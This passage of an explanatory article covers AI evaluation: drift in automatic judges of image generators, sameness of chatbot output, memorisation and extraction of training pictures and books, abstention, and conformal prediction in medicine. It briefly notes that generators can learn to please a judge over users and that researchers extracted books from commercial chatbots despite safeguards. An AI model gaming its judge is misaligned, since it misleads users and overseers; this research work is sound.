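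|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The detector's scores were within about three points of people's for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. The error grew because the pictures changed while the detector stayed the same. It had been trained on photographs in which a dining table, for example, usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table that people would accept, the detector did not find it. This is a distribution shift that affects the detector instead of the generator being tested.

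Drift can also reverse a ranking. Bagel scored three points higher than Gemini when the detector did the scoring, but five points lower when people did. Researchers often report gains of two or three points on this test as progress.

The low scores also hid that the test had become too easy. Many generators now expand a short prompt into a detailed one first. With expanded prompts, the four newest generators all scored at least 94.8% when people judged the pictures, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *EPIC* (2026) describes a similar check in which GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the old judge had failed and passed 190 of them. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge, and it did not re-examine the pictures that had passed.

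Newer tests replace the detector with a network that answers questions about pictures, but this change alone does not stop the drift. Kamath and colleagues asked three versions of such a network, released between August 2024 and September 2025, whether pictures showed everything in the prompt. Each version's answers matched people's judgments well for pictures from generators older than itself, but less well for pictures from newer ones.

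Asking a separate question about each element of the prompt worked better than asking a single question. The researchers' method, Soft-TIFA, combines the probabilities the network gives to each correct answer in a geometric mean, so one missing element lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. If four elements get 0.95 and one gets 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.78, but the geometric mean is 0.61. Soft-TIFA's AUC was 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for the single question. But its scores were too high. It gave Gemini 44.6 on the new test's prompts, whereas people found only 31.0% of the pictures fully correct. The researchers warn that this method may drift too.

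### Five requirements at once

The new test counts every object, property, number and relation in a prompt as one element. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number three, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. Suppose a generator gets each element right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

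so almost a quarter of the pictures contain a mistake. With ten elements, the chance drops to 60%. To get five elements right 95% of the time, the generator would need 99% on each.

Assuming that the errors are independent does not make the example unusually pessimistic. If two errors never occurred in the same picture, the chance of a picture with no errors would be slightly lower, at 75%. It could rise to 95% only if all the errors always occurred together.

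The new test has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten elements. People scored a sample of the pictures element by element. The last column of the table shows the value predicted from the second column if the elements were independent, averaged over the eight lengths. All the generators except Stable Diffusion XL used expanded prompts.

| Picture generator | Elements right | Whole prompts right | Whole prompts predicted |
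|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Bagel | 76.8% | 22.3% | 21% |
| Flux.1-dev | 80.4% | 29.5% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 32.3% | 36% |
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 35.8% | 38% |

Multiplication therefore explains most of the gap between the two scores, but not all of it. The four newest generators averaged close to zero on the longest prompts, where independent errors would give between 7% and 20%. Long prompts probably contain more of the difficult elements. Generators did worst on counting, positions and verbs such as "chasing". Qwen-Image drew 99% of the requested objects but got only 60% of their relative positions right. Many of the errors in colour and material were failures of attribute binding.

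A user who notices a mistake can ask for another picture. With a success rate of 36%, getting a correct picture would take about three attempts on average if every prompt were equally hard. But repeating the request will not help much if the generator cannot draw, for example, seven flamingos.

These generators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones score higher on some tests. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), where each request comes with several reference pictures, GPT-Image-2 scored 90 out of 100 for following instructions and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 47, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. With Gemini 3 Pro, a model from another company, as the judge, the same three generators led, but the next three changed order. The scores come from checklists, so they are closer to the share of requirements met than to the share of pictures that are fully correct. If a generator met each requirement 90% of the time,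 independently of the others, it would meet all five requirements in a request only 59% of the time.

Generators score much lower on harder requests. *GenPuzzle* (2026) gives them a picture of a puzzle and asks for a picture of the solution. People gave Seedream 5.0 Pro 37.5 points, Nano Banana 2.0 29.7 and GPT Image 2 26.5. A generator that is among the best at following descriptions can therefore still fail when it has to work out what to draw.

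The best current automatic judges are useful, but their results depend on how the question is put. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the automatic evaluation matched the majority pass-or-fail verdict of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that require specific evidence from the picture, a judge that answered directly agreed with people only 68.4% of the time.

A judge's mistakes matter more when it also supplies feedback for training, because the generator can learn to produce what the judge scores highly instead of what the user wants. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) therefore scores its trained generators with a second, independent judge that answers the same questions. It also uses a network to answer four yes/no questions about every picture, to detect visual styles that nobody requested. If pictures of kitchens, dogs and bicycles all had sunset lighting,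 each might still match its prompt, but comparing them would show that the generator tends to add that lighting.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied the second kind of error in an online experiment. Some writers got ideas for a short story from a language model, and others wrote without its ideas. According to their published data, 600 people gave 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories.

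Readers found the stories written with ideas from AI more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were more alike than the stories people wrote on their own.

The University of Exeter's press release *AI found to boost individual creativity* points out that writers who learn that AI ideas improve their ratings have a reason to use them more, even though this could make stories as a whole less varied. The experiment covered short stories and the language models of its time, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for novels or with today's models.

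In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied what language models write by themselves. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and chose 100 for the main experiment. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, choosing words at random according to its learned probabilities.

The researchers measured how alike two answers were with a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

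Different models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When the request was for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Asking several models for ideas may therefore add less variety than a user expects. (The two Qwen models come from the same company, so their agreement is the least surprising.)

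### Why rewards narrow variety

One likely cause of sameness is the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers collect people's ratings of answers and train a reward model on them, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Suppose 60% of readers prefer sad stories and 40% prefer funny ones, and the reward for a story is the share of readers who prefer its kind. If the chatbot writes a sad story with probability p, its average reward is

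0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest when p is 1, so writing only sad stories earns the most reward, even though 40% of readers would prefer a funny one.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a common form of this penalty, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of a sad story by e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model first wrote both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up writing sad stories 88% of the time, even though only a small majority of readers prefer them.

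Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that reward models handle differences in taste badly. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each example. The reward models' scores matched human ratings less well for answers that divided people, even when the answers were similar in overall quality. This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers say it is unclear exactly why different models produce similar output, and suggest that models may share data sources or learn from one another's output.

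### How much sameness is normal

Two answers to the same request have a lot in common even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a language and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much similarity these shared features alone produce. They paired answers from the original experiment that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and calculated the similarity of each pair.

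| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To unrelated requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, in the original study | not given | 61% |

The two values in the middle row come from two ways of deciding which ideas differ. Compared with unrelated requests, the models' answers look extremely uniform. Compared with different ideas about the same request, they exceed 0.8 only two to three times as often. (Jiang and colleagues describe their figure for unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.)

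The critics also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, the study's best-known example. The original study had described two clusters of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. In the new test, 80.5% of 750 answers mentioned a river, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, with some answers offering several metaphors. In the older answers that the original researchers shared, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving. The study was therefore wrong to describe two clusters, but nobody disputes that one metaphor dominates. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics the critics tried.

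Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do so may reflect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude only that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect. Doshi and Hauser's experiment has a human baseline because it compared stories written with AI ideas to stories written without them.

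Rewording the request is an easy but partial remedy. The critics tried five new wordings, such as telling the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and all five raised the measured variety. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of answers with a clear main idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers without a clear main idea roughly doubled. The critics did not measure whether the answers were still good.

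Asking for several answers at once might also help. Of the 37 metaphors for time in Jiang and colleagues' data, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several. Companies can reword requests automatically, so users would not have to. Jiang and colleagues think such methods are useful but also want to change training so that models give varied answers by default.

### Copies of training pictures

A model has memorised a work if its weights store the work closely enough for someone to reconstruct it. Researchers usually demonstrate this by getting the model to reproduce the work. An exact match would be too strict for pictures, so Nasr and colleagues counted a generated picture as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. They measured the distance as the square root of the average squared difference between pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this measure, saving a picture as a medium-quality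 JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

The researchers generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, because these were the most likely to be copied. Different random starts should give different pictures, so they treated a group of at least ten nearly identical ones as a sign of memorisation. They then compared the pictures in these groups with the training data.

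This search found 94 copies within the limit, and people identified 13 more by eye. Together, that is about one copy for every 3,300 captions, and the rate for less duplicated pictures would presumably be much lower. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and most were photographs of a recognisable person.

Generators can also copy pictures that appear only once in their training data. Google's larger model Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 such pictures, all highly unusual, and 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures. Both models date from 2022, so these rates may not apply to current generators. The title of *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) makes a more general claim, which would link copying to sameness because a prototypical picture resembles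 many others.

The distance between two pictures' pixels is an imperfect measure of copying. In an experiment with very small pictures, nearly all the closest matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which look alike without any copying. The researchers therefore counted a picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training picture than to other similar ones. Stable Diffusion can draw a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama that is not close to any training picture. By this measure, neither that portrait nor a new picture in a living artist's style is a copy.

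### Copies of books

Texts can be compared exactly, but a short match proves little, because many writers would independently produce a phrase like "two cups on the table". Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum length for a match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this standard to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. At small intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%.

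That figure is low because it is the product of 50 probabilities. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. As a check, the researchers tested books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations, which the models could have learned elsewhere, reached the threshold.

The results differed enormously between books. The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time:

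| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection that contains these books, but it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text memorised, but many had more than 10%. Low averages are therefore correct but a poor guide to how much of a particular author's book was memorised. Companies accused of infringing copyright often use them to argue that memorisation is rare.

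The researchers chose half of the books deliberately, including some very popular ones, so their sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all books a model has memorised. They suspected that popular books would be memorised more because passages from them also appear elsewhere on the internet. This would fit the finding that duplicated pictures are the most likely to be copied.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four commercial chatbots, despite the companies' safeguards. Most attempts with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less, but one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reproduced two books almost completely. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, so other books would probably give lower figures. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and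 told the companies about the results before publishing.

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Cooper criticises another study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models with extra training could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of some books. The study counted every match of five or more consecutive words, gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, and collected 100 outputs per excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book. With so much text on the same subject, many five-word matches could occur without memorisation.

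The study removed matches of five words or more that also appeared in the summary, but a summary can suggest the original wording without repeating it. Cooper notes that the study lacked a control test on books the models had never seen, which would have shown how many matches arise by chance. He co-wrote both of the other book studies, which use the standard he is defending. But he accepts the longest matches in the disputed study, which run to hundreds of words, as evidence of memorisation.

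## Statistical guarantees on error, tested on medical data

Some programs report a confidence level with an answer or show signs of uncertainty, which helps but guarantees nothing. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees that the list contains the true one in, say, 90% of cases. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method. In a study of kidney disease where they did not, the lists contained the true answer for less than a quarter of patients.

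### Stated confidence and repeated answers

The simplest warning sign is low confidence, which is informative only if the program is well calibrated. Language models often start out well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains this with the training loss. If a model's probabilities were consistently too high, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so training would normally have done it already.

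The later training that turns a language model into a chatbot can undo this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four small open models before and after preference optimisation, a stage of this training in which a model learns to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. When the models had to put a number on their own confidence, they mostly gave values near the maximum, although they answered only 35% to 61% of the short factual questions correctly.

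Asking the same question several times can reveal doubt that a single answer hides. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for the doctoral thesis of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, all of them wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned such disagreement into a number. Their software collects ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers, the semantic entropy is

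−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten answers were KRAS G12C and three were KRAS G12D, the entropy would be 0.61. If all ten agreed, it would be zero.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Three other methods scored between 0.69 and 0.70, including one that measured entropy without grouping the answers by meaning. The comparison used older models, such as LLaMA 2, so the figures may differ for current ones.

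The software sometimes groups answers wrongly. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm. A more serious limit is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, and the error goes undetected. For the same reason, a majority vote could not correct the model that always miscalculated 2/7 of 84.

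### When it pays not to answer

A program can abstain, or decline to answer, when its answer is uncertain. Most tests of language models discourage this because, under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess might earn a point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

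p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering raises the average score only when confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's figure of 2 does not match its own formula.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where even a wild guess is worthwhile.

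The rule describes what an ideal test-taker would do, but language models follow it poorly. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), included a test of four frontier models. Moon reports that the models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a program that never answers.

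Moon's own experiments with 12 versions of small open models suggest that a high abstention rate can come from the prompt's wording and have little to do with the stakes. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stakes by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

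Training one of the models to respect thresholds did not fully solve this. The trained model answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" brought that back up to more than 93%.

Software outside the model can also apply the threshold. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer below the threshold. When those questions came from the same collections as the test questions, this worked clearly better at a threshold of 0.5 than letting the models decide whether to answer. When they came from a different collection, the result depended on which collection was used for the correction. Correcting on TriviaQA and testing on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75 scored worse than never answering, but the reverse did not.

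### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction also learns from cases with known answers, but a proof backs the result. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, describe the most common version, which has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Take n other cases with known labels, the calibration set, and give each one a score. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score means that the model did badly on that case.
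3. Choose the share of errors to allow, α, and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one, and return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration patients and accepts a 10% error rate. Since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 60% to pneumonia, 25% to bronchitis and small probabilities to everything else, the list contains both pneumonia and bronchitis, but if it gives 97% to pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia. If no diagnosis reaches 15%, the list is empty.

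A better model gives true labels higher probabilities, which lowers the threshold and makes most lists shorter.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof's only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This is true if all of them are random draws from the same population.

If we rank the 99 calibration patients and the new patient by the scores of their true diagnoses, every order is equally likely, so the new patient has a 1% chance of being in any given one of the 100 places. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

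The list contains the true diagnosis if the new patient's score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. This holds for places 1 to 90, where at most 89 calibration scores are smaller than the new one. From place 91 on, at least 90 are smaller, so the new score is above the threshold and the list misses the diagnosis. The list is therefore right with a probability of exactly 90/100.

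The same argument works for any n. If k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, so there is no kth score and the method has to return every label.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, which may be bad or trained on a different population. It does require that the calibration patients and the new patient come from the same population.

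The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 patients, the coverage from a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 patients by about 1. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu mention that someone aiming for 90% might see 85%. Full conformal prediction, an older version, needs no separate calibration data, but it has to refit the model for every possible label of every new case.

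Ranking can also limit false alarms from semantic entropy. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) compares each new question with a set of questions that the model answered correctly. If there are 99 questions in the set and the model answers the new one correctly, the new question has a 5% chance of having one of the five highest entropies among the 100. Flagging only questions that rank in the top five therefore causes false alarms on at most 5% of correctly answered questions. The paper combines several signals, which requires stricter limits. The method does not bound missed errors, because a misconception that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero.

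### What an average leaves out

Coverage of 90% can hide large differences between patients. If the lists contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 45% of the rest, the average is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The guarantee holds, yet for one patient in ten the list is wrong more often than right.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern in photographs of skin lesions. They used networks to sort the lesions into seven classes and set aside 500 images for calibration. Overall coverage matched the target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles, which are common and harmless, and too low for each of the other six classes, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

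Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual input. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that this is generally impossible with finite data, without strong assumptions about the data or uselessly long lists. Suppose a type of patient is so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains none. The calibration data then look the same whatever illness these patients have. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for them would have to do so whichever illness they had, so it would have to put each possible illness on their list about 90% of the time.

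The hospital can get a guarantee for each of a few large groups, such as men and women, by calibrating separately for each. But every group needs its own calibration cases, and combining characteristics quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, three skin tones and seven diagnoses make 42 groups, which at 100 images each would require 4,200 images, many of them of rare conditions.

Lists are also less useful when there are only two possible answers, such as benign and malignant. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways to reach 90% coverage. A program could return one correct label for 80% of patients, both labels for 10% and one wrong label for 10%. It could also return both labels for 90% and one wrong label for 10%. In the second case, a doctor learns nothing from the list for most patients, and every list with a single label is wrong. When the researchers merged their seven skin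 classes into benign and malignant, most lists contained both.

The second case also shows that a list with a single entry is not necessarily 90% reliable. A doctor who wants to act only on definite answers needs a separate guarantee of accuracy among the cases that the program answers. Some methods provide this by having the program abstain from uncertain cases, using a threshold proven to meet the guarantee. These methods can need a lot of data. On images of tissue slides, 1,000 calibration images were too few to show any further gain in accuracy once the program abstained on more than 40% of cases, and 10,000 gave better results.

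### Coverage when the population changes

The tissue slides, which may or may not contain tumour, came from five clinics. Mehrtens and colleagues trained their networks on data from three clinics and calibrated with 1,000 images. Coverage was correct for new images from those three clinics but not for images from the other two, where staff may prepare and scan tissue differently.

Coverage also failed when the researchers kept the same clinics but changed the proportions of images with and without tumour. Coverage differs between classes, so the average depends on how common each class is. If coverage is 95% for a class that makes up 80% of cases and 70% for the rest, the average is 90%. If the first class shrinks to 40% of cases, the average drops to 80%, even though the images within each class are no different. A clinic with a higher proportion of serious cases than the calibration set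 could have this problem without noticing any difference in its images.

The same change can affect some tasks much more than others. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on eight tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order, using supply-chain data rather than medical data. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the following months, and tested them on data from after July 2020. Coverage dropped by 77 percentage points for payment terms, by more than 70 for two other tasks, by 8 to 19 for four tasks, and by only 0.1 for the last.

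Much of the difference came from what the models relied on. Some depended heavily on transaction numbers, and almost none of the numbers in the test data had occurred in training. Lee measured how much of a model's predictions rested on its most important input. Tasks with a higher share tended to lose more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). Developers can calculate this share before anyone uses the model, so it could serve as an early warning. But it worked much less well for random forests and neural networks than for boosted trees, and it was also high for the task that lost only 0.1 points.

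The most dramatic failure is in Eniolade's *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026). Eniolade trained five common types of model to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in Vellore, India. Of the 400 patients, 279 were used for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. All five models had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the test patients. Eniolade then applied them to 97 hospital patients from Boston. The last two columns of the table give the share of patients whose list was empty, calculated from the published figures.

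| Model | Coverage, India | Coverage, Boston | Empty lists, India | Empty lists, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
| Boosted trees | 97% | 23% | 3% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 8% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 0% | 1% |

The target was 90%. (The 80% for logistic regression in India may be partly bad luck, since both the calibration set and the test set were small.)

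In the Indian data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs, such as appetite and swelling of the feet, were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label, and its coverage was 23 out of 97. The number of Boston patients with the disease was also 23, so the model may have labeled everyone as ill.

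Eniolade stresses that these figures do not estimate how such models would perform in a real hospital. The Boston records are a small public sample meant for trying out software. AUC also fell surprisingly low, to between 0.48 and 0.58, which is about the level of random guessing. Eniolade used a formula based on creatinine, a substance in the blood, to identify the Boston patients with kidney disease, and creatinine was also one of the models' inputs. Even a mediocre model should have been able to use it, so some of the failure may come from how the two data sets were matched. The study is still a clear example of how far coverage can fall when the assumption behind it does not hold.

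### Repairing the guarantee

The most direct fix is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new population. When Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the two new clinics, coverage returned to its target. The networks had never trained on images from those clinics, but the proof doesn't require that. The drawback is that experts have to label images from every clinic. Three other methods are designed to reduce this effort or to keep up with continuing change.

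**Reweighting** counts some calibration cases more than others. To match Boston's proportions, each ill patient in the Indian calibration set would count as 0.237 ÷ 0.625, or about 0.38 patients, and each healthy one as 0.763 ÷ 0.375, or about 2.03. The threshold is then the lowest score at which the combined weight of all cases with that score or less reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new patient's weight.

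This requires no labels from the new population, but someone must know the new proportions, for example from a hospital's past records. It also assumes that ill patients' data look the same at both hospitals, and that healthy patients' data do too. The seven missing inputs make that false for the kidney patients. Another version handles changes in the inputs, such as an older population, but assumes that the ratio between the old and new frequencies of each input is known and that patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both places. Unequal weights also make the threshold less certain. With the weights above, the 60 calibration patients would provide only about as much information as 37 equally weighted ones.

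**Adaptive updating** changes the threshold while the program is in use. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021 for data that keep changing. α starts at 0.1, and the software adjusts it whenever it learns a case's true label. If the list contained the label, α rises by, say, 0.001, which makes later lists slightly shorter. If the list missed it, α falls by 0.009, which makes them longer. Nine increases offset one decrease, so in the long run about one list in ten misses the true label.

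This works for any kind of change, but the true labels must arrive soon after each prediction. It would help little in breast cancer screening, where some labels take two years to arrive. The guarantee is also an average over time, so a month with many misses followed by a month of overlong lists would satisfy it.

Lee found that adaptive updating restored coverage after severe changes but made the lists substantially less informative. The kidney models show how large this loss can be. If a model gives each patient one of two labels and is right for 24%, it is wrong for 76%. Adjusting the threshold can lengthen the lists but cannot make the model better at telling the two labels apart, so the software would have to return both labels for at least 66% of patients to bring the misses down to 10%.

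**Audited prediction**, the method of Zhou and colleagues, makes better use of a small labelled sample from the new population than plain recalibration does. It splits the sample in two and uses one part to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model is right about a given case. If the old model predicts that a patient is ill, and the audit model gives this a 30% chance of being right, the combined probabilities are 30% for ill and 70% for healthy. The method uses the other part of the sample to calibrate these probabilities in the usual way, so the proof applies and guarantees average coverage.

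A variant also guarantees coverage separately for groups of patients defined by the audit model's confidence in the old model. This comes closer to the ideal of reliable lists for everyone, but the lists get longer where the old model is weak, and longer still when the groups are small.

The method needs no assumption about how the population has changed, but it does assume that future cases will resemble the new sample. If the population changes again, as it does in fraud detection when criminals switch tactics, someone has to collect another sample. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer cases for calibration, so only 100 of 200 cases might be available to set the threshold.

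### Can a fall in coverage serve as an alarm?

Eniolade considers the failure useful because a fall in coverage from 97% to 22% would immediately show anyone running the program that the model no longer suited its patients. Coverage gives a clearer sign of this than a confidence score because it can be compared with a target.

A drop in coverage from 90% to 22% can be detected with very few labelled patients. Among ten patients, the chance of five or more misses is about 0.2% at 90% coverage and about 99% at 22%. Smaller drops are much harder to detect, and a hospital would need roughly 700 labelled patients to reliably distinguish 87% coverage from 90%.

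The weak point of the argument is "at once", because measuring coverage requires the true diagnoses, and if these arrive months later, the alarm does too. The available diagnoses may also be unrepresentative, since doctors mostly order further tests for patients who already look ill. The recorded diagnosis of sepsis depends partly on what doctors decide to do, so even complete records would give a doubtful coverage figure. A hospital that has the true diagnoses can also calculate the model's ordinary accuracy, which would have revealed the failure in Boston just as well.

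An alarm that needs no labels would be more useful, and the lists can sometimes serve as one. For the boosted trees, the share of empty lists rose from 3% in India to 53% in Boston, which anyone monitoring the program could have seen on the first day. But the logistic regression returned exactly one label for every Boston patient, and the support vector machine returned slightly fewer empty lists than before. Coverage was just as bad for these two models, so normal-looking lists are not evidence that a model still works.

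Software that compares new inputs with old ones has the opposite weakness. In Lee's study, standard detectors of distribution shift raised an alarm for all eight tasks, including the one whose coverage hardly changed, and the strength of their signal barely predicted how much coverage a task lost.

Checking coverage therefore makes most sense before a hospital starts using a program. Staff could establish the true diagnoses of perhaps 100 recent patients and count how many of the program's lists contain them. Ten or twenty patients would be enough to reveal a collapse in coverage like the one in Boston. The hospital could then use the whole group to recalibrate the program, which would restore the guarantee as long as the hospital's mix of patients stayed the same. With a poor model, though, many of the lists would be too long to help.

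## Exact checking of learned guesses: delivery routes and mathematical proofs

Conformal prediction limits how often a program is wrong over many cases. For some problems, an exact check can settle whether one particular answer is right. A learned system proposes an answer, and a separate procedure with no learned parts accepts it only if it passes a test that no wrong answer can pass. A courier company can use such a check to confirm that its route is at most 5% longer than the shortest possible one, even if nobody knows the shortest one.

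### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes many trial divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the two numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. Evidence that makes an answer easy to check is called a certificate.

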